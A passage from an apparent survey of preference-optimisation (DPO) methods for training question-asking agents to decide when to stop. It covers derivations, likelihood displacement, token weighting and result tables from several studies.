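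| Training | Choice of action (macro F1) | Answers after a question (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| DPO, stronger model's response over a weaker model's | 59.4 | 35.6 |
| Fixed pairs of opposite actions | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| The same, with the policy's own responses | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| The same, with simulated conversations (full ACT) | 82.2 | 57.2 |

DPO did worse than SFT when the pairs compared a stronger model with a weaker one and ignored the choice of action. Contrasting opposite actions improved the agent's timing, and adding the agent's own responses to the pairs improved it further. Simulating the rest of the conversation hardly changed the timing but made the answers after a question much better. This makes sense because the recording already shows the right action, while the value of a particular question becomes clear only later in the conversation.

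ACT's advantage over SFT shrank with more data. With 250 conversations, ACT scored 89.6 on the choice of action and SFT scored 86.9. On Abg-CoQA, a reading-comprehension task, the trained models all scored between 44 and 54. One DPO baseline chose the labelled action 88% of the time but had a macro F1 of only 49, which suggests that it almost never chose the rarer action. ACT also treats the recorded action as correct. Chen and colleagues call this their biggest limitation, because the agent is trained to imitate unnecessary questions in the recordings.

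The gain from the policy's own responses suggests that candidates should come from the model being trained. Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *SDPO* for social conversations, such as persuading a friend to go camping. They used either their own SFT agent or GPT-4-turbo to generate the preferred side of each pair. GPT-4-turbo's conversations scored higher, but the agent trained on them did worse. It scored 8.11 out of 10 for achieving its goal, compared with 8.42 when trained on its own conversations. They note that GPT-4-turbo's outputs were much less probable under the model than the rejected ones, and suggest that this larger gap may explain the result.

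### Ranking questions by their wording

Trainers can judge each question on its own instead of simulating conversations. *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) does this with follow-up questions from r/AskDocs, a medical forum. It lists six attributes of a good question: it should be clear, focused on a specific gap, answerable by the patient, medically accurate, relevant to the diagnosis and free of wording that leads the patient towards one explanation.

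For each of 4,463 training questions and each attribute, a large model wrote a better and a worse version, trying to keep the other attributes unchanged. For example, "Do you have a family history of breast cancer?" is better on focus than "Has anyone in your family been sick?" The original and its two versions form three pairs per attribute, or about 80,000 pairs in all. A model then judged each pair, and Li and colleagues discarded the 13.9% in which its verdict didn't match the intended change. They trained a separate model for each attribute and averaged the models' weights.

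They tested the trained model in MediQ, a simulator in which one component asks a patient questions and another gives the diagnosis. On 302 multiple-choice cases, the 8-billion-parameter model raised accuracy from 72.5% to 88.1%, cutting errors by 56.6%. Much of this gain didn't require preference pairs, since SFT on the original and improved questions reached 85.8%. DPO got seven more cases right than SFT with this model, and twelve more with a 3-billion-parameter model.

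Specific attributes were more useful than a general instruction to make a question better or worse. With the smaller model, pairs built on the six attributes gave 87.8% accuracy, against 83.8% for the general instruction. Yet a GPT-4o judge preferred each trained model's questions to the untrained model's at about the same rate, and medical experts rated the two trained models the same. A version trained by reinforcement learning won 98% of the judge's comparisons but reached only 84.4% accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute part of this to the patient records, which contain only what forum users had asked about, so a better question may get no answer. Even so, a judge's opinion of a question does not reliably predict its effect on the diagnosis.

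A more basic objection is that these attributes provide no stopping rule. "Do you smoke?" is just as clear, focused and answerable after the agent has all the evidence it needs. Relevance comes closest to a stopping rule, since a question that can't change the diagnosis is hardly relevant. But each pair only ranks one question above another, so there is always a preferred question, even when the agent should ask none. The test in MediQ doesn't address stopping either, because Li and colleagues replaced only the component that writes the questions and measured only diagnostic accuracy.

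An agent that decides both what to ask and when to stop needs the stop action among its candidates. This matters less if another component decides when to stop, as in CaRT. With stopping included, attribute pairs could improve how the agent words its questions, and pairs that compare asking with stopping could teach it whether to ask at all.

### One turn, a segment or a whole conversation

The pairs so far mostly compare single outputs, even when the ranking depends on what happens later. A pair can also contain several turns on each side. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compares whole runs of an agent on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. An expert's run is preferred, and a run by the SFT model is rejected.

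The two runs soon reach different states, so $Z(s)$ no longer cancels. Shi and colleagues respond by changing what has to stay close to the reference. Instead of the probabilities of actions in each state, they constrain how often the agent visits each combination of state and action. This replaces $Z(s)$ with a single constant for all states. A longer run would still contain that constant more times, so they also adjust for length. In the resulting loss, called DMPO, the decision at step $t$ of a run with $T$ decisions has the weight

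$$\phi(t,T)=\gamma^{t}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^{T}},$$

where $t$ starts at 0 and the discount $\gamma$ is below 1. The weight is 1 for the first decision and falls from there. In a conversation with four questions and a stop, $\gamma=0.9$ gives the stop a weight of about 0.16. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 can't raise it above 0.2. The stop action always comes last, so this method gives it the least weight of any decision in the conversation.

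On the shopping task, DMPO scored 0.701, against 0.698 for an earlier method that applied DPO to whole runs and 0.631 for SFT. On familiar types of science task, the three methods scored 0.724, 0.685 and 0.568 respectively. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies the approach to agents that work in a computer terminal, pairing higher-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones from the same environment.

Kong and colleagues object that whole conversations are too coarse a unit to compare. Most turns in a failed conversation may be good, but training treats them as mistakes. If both conversations start from scratch, the better one may have succeeded only because the other person was more cooperative. They also argue that DMPO applies its discount twice and that its adjustment for length lacks a rigorous proof.

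Their alternative compares segments. GPT-4o finds a turn where the agent went wrong, and the agent generates five new conversations starting just before that turn. If the best one beats the original, GPT-4o selects the part that made the difference. The pair consists of that segment and one with the same number of turns from the original conversation. Because the segments are equal in length, the constant cancels without any adjustment.

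The table shows how well the agents achieved their social goals, as rated by GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Unit of comparison | Talking to a copy of itself | Talking to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| One turn | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| Whole conversation (DMPO) | 8.28 | 8.00 |
| Segment | 8.56 | 8.13 |

Persuasion often takes several turns, so it makes sense that the model learns less from a single turn here. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the choice of unit, because a segment also gives the model more turns to learn from. An agent can also score better and still take longer to finish. With GPT-4o, the segment-trained agent averaged 10.8 turns, compared with 9.6 after SFT, and used more words in each.

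Length is a particular difficulty for pairs about stopping. When Kong and colleagues paired three rejected turns with one preferred turn, or five rejected turns with three preferred ones, training collapsed and the model could no longer hold a normal conversation. When the preferred segment was longer, training worked but the results were worse than with equal lengths. Unequal lengths may not always be this harmful, since Chen and colleagues can pair a simulated exchange of several turns with a single response, and they report no collapse.

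But a pair that contrasts stopping now with asking too many questions has sides of unequal length, which is the case that failed. If the preferred conversation stops immediately and the rejected one asks three more questions before stopping, the preferred side has one turn and the rejected side has four. Cutting the rejected side to one turn leaves a comparison between stopping and asking the first unnecessary question, which is an ordinary stop contrast. Segments are better suited to sequences of questions in which the value of the first depends on the second.

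## How the DPO update changes the probability of stopping

A preference pair records which of two outputs is better, but not how probable either should be. To determine those probabilities, DPO assumes that the labels reflect a hidden reward and that the policy is penalised for departing from the reference model. If the penalty is small enough, a slight preference for asking can produce an agent that hardly ever stops.

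### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from an objective that reinforcement learning also uses. If an output $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r(s,a)$, the best policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\bigl[r(s,a)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\bigr).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's outputs. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the same outputs. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and grows as the two diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy to outputs for which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer, which for a symptom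 checker might mean asking every patient the same question.

The two terms combine into one expression:

$$\beta\log Z(s)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\bigr),\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}.$$

The normalising term $Z(s)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which makes the remaining divergence zero. Under $\pi^*$, each output's probability is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(s)$. If asking has a reward 0.1 higher than stopping, the odds of asking over stopping rise by a factor of 2.7 at $\beta=0.1$ but only 1.1 at $\beta=1$.

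Solving for $r$ gives the expression from the previous section, in which the reward is $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(s)$. DPO connects this reward to the labels through the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. If $a^+$ is the preferred output and $a^-$ the rejected one, the probability of that label is

$$P(a^+\succ a^-\mid s)=\sigma\bigl(r(s,a^+)-r(s,a^-)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

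Equal rewards give each output a 50% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 1 makes it 73% for the better one. Substituting the expression for the reward cancels $Z(s)$. DPO then puts the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ and minimises the negative log-probability of the labels. For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}.$$

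The *margin* $\Delta$ measures how much the probability of the preferred output has risen relative to that of the rejected one since training began. It is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. An increase of 1 nat in log probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

The gradient with respect to the model's weights is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(a^+\mid s)-\nabla\log\pi(a^-\mid s)\bigr].$$

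Training moves the weights against the gradient, which pushes the probability of the preferred output up and that of the rejected output down. Both pushes are scaled by the same factor, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is close to $\beta$ when the policy has shifted strongly towards the rejected output relative to the reference model, and shrinks towards zero as the margin $\Delta$ grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this factor could cause the model's text to degenerate.

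At the first update the policy is still the reference model, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of $\log 2\approx 0.693$ and a weight of $\beta/2$. A pair in which asking is preferred gets this weight even in a state where the reference model already asks almost every time.

### Mixed labels in a state with two actions

Suppose an agent can either ask one fixed question or stop. The reference model asks with probability 0.60, and 60% of the labels mark asking as the preferred action. DPO changes this policy even though the two rates match.

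The average loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)=0.6$, which makes the margin $\Delta$ equal to $\mathrm{logit}(0.6)/\beta$. Here $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds of $p$, and $\mathrm{logit}(0.6)\approx 0.405$. With only two actions, the margin is also the change in the log-odds of asking. At $\beta=0.1$, the log-odds rise by 4.05, from 0.405 to 4.46, and the probability of asking rises to 0.99. At $\beta=1$, the log-odds rise by only 0.405, and the probability rises to 0.69.

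DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of stopping by the odds that the labels prefer stopping, raised to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ this is the tenth power, so small differences in the labels become very large differences in behaviour.

| Labels favouring asking | Probability of asking at the optimum, β = 0.1 | Probability of asking at the optimum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.50 |
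| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 80% | more than 0.9999 | 0.86 |

SFT on the same choices would teach the agent to ask 60% of the time. DPO instead treats the 60% as evidence that asking has a somewhat higher reward, and with a low $\beta$ even a small difference in reward can move the policy far from the reference model. That may be right if six in ten pharmacists would ask the man with a cold one more question because asking is slightly better. But if the 60% comes from mixing finished and unfinished conversations that the model can't tell apart, it is wrong, because the agent would almost never stop in the finished ones. Raising the share of labels that favour asking from 40% to 60% raises the probability of asking from 0.03 to 0.99, so a modest bias in the labels can determine whether the agent asks or stops.

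If every label in a state favours asking, the loss has no finite optimum, because it keeps falling as the probability of stopping approaches zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Many preference datasets contain just one label per state, so when training stops and the updates from similar states with different labels may limit the change more than $\beta$ does.

One epoch, a single pass through the pairs, need not reach the optimum even when it is finite. At the first update, the average gradient on the log-odds has magnitude $\beta(0.6-0.5)$, which is 0.01 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.1 at $\beta=1$. The gradient is therefore a tenth as large at the lower $\beta$, while the optimum is ten times as far away in log-odds. Ten steps of plain gradient descent on the log-odds, with a step size of 1, raise the probability of asking from 0.60 to 0.62 at $\beta=0.1$ and to 0.69 at $\beta=1$. A short run can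 therefore change the policy less at the lower $\beta$, even though the optimum there is much more extreme.

Real training differs from this calculation because common optimisers rescale the gradients and all states share the same weights. But an epoch is still a limited number of small steps. $\beta$ alone doesn't determine how far DPO moves the stopping rate, so the change has to be measured.

### A long question against a one-token stop

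In practice, the two actions differ greatly in length. DPO uses the log-probability of the whole output, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For example, a stop contrast might prefer a 20-token question to a one-token stop action whose reference probability is 0.40. After some training, the question might have gained an average of 0.05 nats per token, and the stop action might have lost 1 nat.

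The question's log-probability has risen by $20\times 0.05=1$ nat, so the two outputs contribute equally to the margin of 2. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss has fallen by only about a seventh, from 0.693 to $-\log\sigma(0.2)\approx 0.598$, while the probability of stopping has fallen by more than half, from 0.40 to $0.40\times e^{-1}\approx 0.15$. The update's weight has also changed little, from 0.050 to 0.045, so further training would keep lowering the probability of stopping.

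The one-nat increase in the question's log-probability has a much smaller effect on behaviour. If each of its tokens had a probability of 0.7 before training, the probability of that exact wording rises from about 0.0008 to 0.0022. Nearly all the probability lost by stopping has therefore gone to other outputs. If these are all questions, the agent now asks a question 85% of the time instead of 60%. That accounts for 0.35 of the one-nat increase, and the rest comes from the agent being more likely to use this wording when it asks a question.

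The loss can fall to the same value without any change in how often the agent stops. If the 19 tokens after the first gain about 0.105 nats each, and the probabilities of the first token and the stop action stay the same, the margin is again 2 and the loss 0.598. The agent has learned to prefer one wording once it has decided to ask, but it still stops 40% of the time. A falling loss on stop contrasts is therefore poor evidence that the agent has learned when to stop. The probability of the stop action is more informative, and trainers can read it directly from the model at each labelled state.

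Pairs in which stopping is preferred have a different limitation. If the stop action has a probability of 0.40, its log-probability can rise by at most 0.92 nats, which brings the probability to 1. The log-probability of the rejected question can fall by any amount. To build a margin of 2 nats, training must lower the log-probability of the question's wording by at least 1.08 nats, and it could lower it by the full 2 and leave the probability of stopping unchanged. The agent might then ask a different unnecessary question. Where asking is preferred, the log-probability of stopping can fall without limit. Equal numbers of pairs in each direction therefore don't guarantee equal and opposite effects on the stopping rate.

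*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces part of this to the original formulation, which implicitly treats every output as having length one, however many tokens it contains. Some variants instead divide each output's log-probability by its number of tokens. In the example, the question would then contribute 0.05 to the margin and the stop action would contribute 1, so about 95% of the margin would come from stopping. This would concentrate training on the decision to stop, but would also make a one-token action much more sensitive than a question to labelling errors.

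### When the preferred output also loses probability

The margin can grow even if both outputs become less probable. If the log-probability of a preferred question falls by 1 nat and that of the rejected stop action falls by 3, the margin grows by 2 nats. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the general point that DPO controls the relative margin and doesn't directly constrain either output's own probability, or where the lost probability goes. If these were the only two possible outputs, one would have to become more probable when the other became less so, but both can fall because a language model can produce many others.

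*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect *likelihood displacement*. Other researchers had already attributed the fall in the probability of preferred outputs to limited model capacity, multi-token outputs or the earlier SFT stage. Razin and colleagues produced it with one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and most of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

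A shift of probability to an equivalent answer is called benign, and a shift to an opposite answer is called catastrophic. For an agent, even a shift to an equivalent answer could matter. If the software ends the conversation only when the agent outputs "STOP", moving probability from "STOP" to "Stop" makes the conversation less likely to end.

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely, as a simplified example shows. A language model scores each possible token by comparing the token's vector with its internal representation of the text so far. Suppose these vectors lie on a single line, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the representation by the difference between their vectors, $-1-(-1.5)=+0.5$. Multiplying this shift by each token's vector gives the change in its score: −0.75 for "Never", −0.5 for "No" and +0.5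 for "Yes". "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the preferred token tends to lose more when its vector is closely aligned with that of the rejected token.

In their larger experiment, they used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Comparing one refusal with another had moved probability towards compliance, and the worry is that comparing one question with another could similarly move probability towards ending the conversation.

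A question pair also compares two outputs of the same kind. Training an agent to prefer "What is your temperature?" to "Have you measured your temperature?" could make both questions less likely and stopping more likely, even though nobody labelled stopping as better. This is only a possibility, because Razin and colleagues didn't test agents that ask questions, but it gives trainers a reason to watch the stopping rate when they train on question pairs alone.

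Pairs that contrast stopping with continuing should be safer on this account, because the two outputs are of different kinds. Razin and colleagues developed a similarity score, based on the model's internal representations, that predicted which pairs would cause the most displacement. After they adjusted the score for length, pairs with one refusal and one compliant response tended to score lower than pairs with two responses of the same kind. Without the adjustment, however, high-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the preferred one, which is also the case when a one-token stop is preferred to a 20-token question.

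Later studies found displacement in other settings. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred and rejected responses both became much less probable, in training and on held-out test data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that many preferred outputs became much less probable after one epoch of DPO. In one experiment, 35.57% of the preferred outputs whose probability fell in the first epoch kept losing probability through the fourth, compared with 1.64% under an alternative loss. *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, found that the preferred output's reward under DPO rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected output's fell to −25. On the usual definition, a positive reward means that the output is still more probable than under the reference model, so this is a milder case than those of Razin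 and colleagues.

The cause of displacement is only partly understood. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute it to similarity between the preferred and rejected responses, but measure similarity in different ways. The choice of measure matters because the number of edits between two responses, which earlier work had suggested, didn't predict displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

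### Adding an SFT term

A common remedy is to keep imitating the preferred output during DPO. The combined loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-\lambda\log\pi(a^+\mid s),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added SFT term. Some versions divide this term by the output's length. The idea isn't specific to DPO. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe two related methods, SLiC-HF and RRHF, that combine a ranking loss with imitation of a good response. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes DPO with $\beta=0.1$ and an SFT term weighted at 0.2, which helped to preserve formatting and to stop preferred responses from losing probability.

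The SFT term can also counteract the amplification of mixed labels. In the two-action example, 60% of the preferred outputs are questions and 40% are stops, so imitation alone would give a 0.60 probability of asking. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the combined optimum is about 0.65 instead of 0.99. The term can protect the stop action only if some pairs prefer stopping. If every pair prefers asking, the SFT examples are all questions, and the term raises the probability of asking, as DPO does.

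In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the fall in refusals. Training without that term on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised the refusal rate more than adding the term did. For an agent that asks questions, this suggests removing pairs of near-identical questions before relying on a correction to the loss.

Keeping the preferred output's probability stable doesn't protect all of the model's other abilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs about financial filings, using length-normalised DPO with an SFT term. The preferred outputs stayed close to their original probability, and over 96% of the margin came from suppressing the rejected ones. Accuracy hardly changed on a task that required copying three fields from a filing, but it fell by 30 percentage points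 on a task that required choosing one of five short labels for a query.

The preference pairs contained no examples of either task. A stop label is also a short, fixed output, so it might be vulnerable in the same way if the pairs rarely include it. Yuan tested only one model and didn't repeat the training without the SFT term, so the experiment can't show whether that term reduced the damage or contributed to it.

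### TD-DPO and the end of a message

DPO can also affect when a model ends a single message, rather than the whole conversation. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *TD-DPO*, using a model that plays the clinician in Chinese-language conversations with autistic children. The clinician should correct a child's factual error, or return to the task when the child changes the subject. A sycophantic model instead agrees with the error or follows the new subject. If a child says that excavators have wings, for example, it confirms this and carries on.

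To build preference pairs, Lai and colleagues took real conversations and had GPT-4.1 replace the child's last remark with an error or an evasion. Their SFT model then replied. If the reply was sycophantic, it became the rejected output, and GPT-4.1 edited it as little as possible to produce the preferred one. If the reply was good, it became the preferred output, and GPT-4.1 wrote a sycophantic version as the rejected one. An expert then removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing.

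Because the two replies in a pair share much of their text, Lai and colleagues wanted training to focus on the differences. Their method, Token-level Difference DPO (TD-DPO), leaves the preferred reply's log-probability as it is but weights each token of the rejected reply:

$$\log\pi_{\text{weighted}}(a^-\mid s)=\sum_t w_t\,\log\pi(a^-_t\mid s,a^-_{<t}).$$

Here $a^-_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $a^-_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The weight $w_t$ is 2 for tokens that differ from the preferred reply and 0.5 for tokens the replies share. The rest of the loss is the same as in DPO.

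The table shows the percentage of test replies that GPT-4.1 judged free of sycophancy.

| Model | SFT | DPO | TD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Chinese-8B-Chat | 61.0 | 78.6 | 88.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 63.7 | 79.7 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.2 | 86.8 | 92.3 |

GPT-4.1 isn't an independent judge because it also wrote the edits in the training pairs, but a human expert's ratings were similar (87.9% for DPO and 92.9% for TD-DPO with Qwen). TD-DPO's lead over DPO with Qwen is just ten of the 182 test replies. Using rejected examples produced the larger gain, as further SFT on the preferred replies alone reached only 68.1% with Qwen.

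Besides its improvement, DPO made replies nearly twice as long as the SFT model's and more repetitive. For the child who thought that excavators have wings, the DPO model corrected the error and then repeatedly asked, in the same message, what type of machine it was. The figures below are for Qwen. SimPO is a variant of DPO that divides log-probabilities by length.

| Training | Average tokens per reply | Replies of 30 tokens or more | Repeated four-token sequences |
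|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.54 | 2.20% | 0.98% |
| DPO | 17.76 | 10.44% | 4.13% |
| SimPO | 7.94 | 1.10% | 0.36% |
| TD-DPO | 7.75 | 0.55% | 0.33% |

Lai and colleagues gave each model the conversation and the full reference reply, then measured the probability that the next token would be the end-of-sequence token, which ends the message. This probability was substantially lower after DPO than after SFT. They then let each model continue for 16 more tokens, and the DPO model remained less likely to end its message throughout. The TD-DPO model stayed close to the SFT model. DPO also changed the probabilities of shared tokens more than TD-DPO did, which fits their explanation that standard DPO disturbs text unrelated to the preference.

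The training pairs may have contributed to the longer replies. The preferred replies averaged 16.3 characters and the rejected ones 12.8, so the model could have learned that longer replies are better. But training with SimPO on the same pairs kept replies short, so the difference in length can't be the whole cause.

TD-DPO may also work partly by favouring the end of the message. If the end-of-sequence token counts as shared text, it has a weight of 1 in the preferred reply and 0.5 in the rejected one, leaving a net push towards ending. Applying the weights only to the preferred reply would reverse that push. In Lai and colleagues' tests, replies averaged 17.2 tokens with that version and 11.0 with the weights applied to both replies. The longer replies fit this explanation, though the two versions also treat the other tokens differently.

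When training Llama 3, Meta's researchers observed that including end-of-message tokens in the DPO loss could make the model repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly. They hypothesised that when a token appears in both the preferred and the rejected response, DPO pushes its probability up in one and down in the other. They therefore left end-of-message tokens out of the loss. Whether DPO increases or reduces repetition also depends on the preference pairs. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), DPO on about 7,000 examples whose preferred responses had no repetition made repetitive loops less common.

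### Ending a message and ending a conversation

In principle, training can change when an agent ends a message without changing when it ends the conversation, and vice versa. An agent that often fails to end its messages promptly might ask the man with a cold for his temperature three times in one turn, yet still stop the conversation at the right point. Another might write short, clean questions but never stop asking them.

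The evidence that the probabilities of ending a message and ending a conversation change together is weak. Lai and colleagues measured only the end of a message, and their simulated conversations with children all lasted 20 turns, so the models could not end one early. Kong and colleagues' segment-trained agent produced longer turns and more of them, but they didn't test whether the two changes had a common cause. Levy and colleagues measured conversation-level stopping after each stage of training, which gives more direct evidence of how DPO affects the stop action.

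If trainers implement the stop action as a special token, a training program that follows Meta's recipe and leaves all special tokens out of the loss would leave out the stop action too. A preference pair that contrasts stopping with asking a question would still raise or lower the probability of the question, but it would no longer directly train the probability of stopping. Trainers can avoid this by writing the stop action as an ordinary label, separate from the token that ends every message. This also lets them measure the probabilities of the label and the token separately.

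## The order of the stages: a three-stage pipeline measured step by step

A later training stage can undo what an earlier one taught, and testing only the finished agent won't show where the change happened. Levy and colleagues therefore measured both stopping rates at several points during training. During SFT, their agent learned to stop once it had the required evidence, but it also began to stop too often without it. Stop contrasts, added at the end, made the agent ask more reliably, but it lost most of its new ability to stop.

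According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), trainers often begin with SFT to establish useful behaviour and then use preference optimisation to adjust how the model ranks what it can already do. A stage can improve one measure and worsen another. In *Plan-Grounded Large Language Models for Dual Goal Conversational Settings*, Glória-Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2024) trained assistants that guide people through recipes. Applying DPO after SFT reduced the overlap between the assistants' replies and the reference replies, yet GPT-4 rated the DPO models' replies more favourably.

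### The questioner, the drafter and the need graph

Levy and colleagues call their method Q&D, after the two parts of the agent. The *questioner* asks one question at a time or stops. The *drafter* rewrites a draft answer after each question, using the evidence found so far. Levy and colleagues train only the questioner, which is based on Qwen3-8B. The drafter is a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, which is 15 times larger.

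Freezing the drafter makes it easier to credit each question for its results, because every change in the state then comes from what a question retrieved. If both models were learning, a better draft might come from a better question or from better drafting.

At each step, the questioner's input is the task, the evidence, the draft and its earlier questions. Its next question is the query for a keyword search over the ten or twenty paragraphs supplied with the task, and the search returns two to five of them.

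Levy and colleagues label and score the questioner's decisions using a *need graph*. It lists the pieces of evidence a task requires and records which of them the agent can name only after finding another. In the pharmacy, the man's temperature would depend on his fever in this way. One test task is the question "When does Meet Me in the birthplace of Gracie's director take place?" The agent has to find out who directed the film *Gracie* (Davis Guggenheim), where he was born (St. Louis) and when *Meet Me in St. Louis* is set. It can ask about the director immediately, but it can't give the second film's full title until it knows the birthplace.

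Before training, the questioner found the director and his birthplace, asked for the birthplace four more times, and stopped without the last fact. Levy and colleagues trained the final questioner twice, with different random seeds. One version found all three facts in five questions, while the other found two and reached the eight-question limit.

The graphs come from three question-answering benchmarks, MuSiQue, StrategyQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose creators had already broken each question into steps. The questioner never receives a graph, so it can also work on tasks without one.

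### The recipe

The SFT data contain 14,302 decisions. If the agent already had all the required evidence, the target is the stop action. Otherwise, the target is the best of the sampled questions, provided its score, based on what followed it, exceeds a fixed minimum. The data exclude states where no question exceeds that minimum. Levy and colleagues train on these examples for two epochs.

They then apply DPO to question pairs for one epoch. *BALAR* (2026) describes a similar sequence for an agent that questions patients, with SFT followed by DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring available questions. Levy and colleagues add another epoch of DPO, on the following mixture.

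| Pairs in the final stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Question pairs | 11,305 | 36% |
| Stop contrasts with a stop that the agent had actually made | 1,249 | 4% |
| Synthesised stop contrasts | 18,919 | 60% |
| Total | 31,473 | 100% |

Levy and colleagues synthesise a stop contrast for unfinished states in which no sampled run stopped. In each state, they label the best sampled question, however poor, as better than stopping. This brings the states that had no target during SFT back into training.

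Both DPO stages use the loss from the previous section with $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. Training changes only a small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter. The final stage takes 1,968 updates.

### What each stage did to stopping

Levy and colleagues compared their models on development tasks, which they used to choose between models and kept separate from the final test. The first table covers 132 tasks from MuSiQue and the second covers 333 from StrategyQA. "Coverage gain" is the percentage-point increase in the share of required evidence a model found after training, compared with the same model before training. The last row averages the two versions of the final questioner.

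**MuSiQue**

| Training | Stop-when-done rate | Ask-when-not-done rate | Coverage gain | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 96.4% | – | 6.29 |
| SFT | 95.1% | 86.8% | +4.9 | 3.05 |
| SFT, then question pairs | 98.7% | 86.0% | +16.7 | 2.47 |
| SFT, then stop contrasts alone | 10.1% | 99.6% | −0.5 | 6.95 |
| SFT, then the full mixture | 92.6% | 89.0% | +6.8 | 3.36 |
| SFT, then question pairs, then the full mixture | 42.7% | 94.4% | +15.6 | 4.24 |

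**StrategyQA**

| Training | Stop-when-done rate | Ask-when-not-done rate | Coverage gain | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 96.3% | – | 5.59 |
| SFT | 90.7% | 83.0% | +8.0 | 1.34 |
| SFT, then question pairs | 98.0% | 83.4% | +8.4 | 1.28 |
| SFT, then stop contrasts alone | 9.7% | 98.1% | −1.7 | 5.75 |
| SFT, then the full mixture | 86.9% | 85.4% | +8.4 | 1.47 |
| SFT, then question pairs, then the full mixture | 54.5% | 90.9% | +8.0 | 2.13 |

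For the coverage gain, each trained model runs until it stops, and the untrained model gets at most the same number of questions. If the untrained model stops first, the trained model's extra questions still count, so this comparison can favour the trained model slightly more than one with equal numbers of questions would.

SFT improved the stop-when-done rate more than any other stage, but it lowered the ask-when-not-done rate by about 10 points on MuSiQue and 13 on StrategyQA. Question pairs changed both rates little after SFT, but on MuSiQue they greatly improved what the agent found with its questions.

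Training on stop contrasts alone produced an agent that almost never stopped. It learned to prefer any question to stopping, but evidently not which questions to ask. It asked more than twice as many questions as the SFT model but found no more evidence than the untrained one. Its questions were also repetitive, with 45% of the three-word sequences in its questions for a MuSiQue task being distinct, compared with 83% after SFT.

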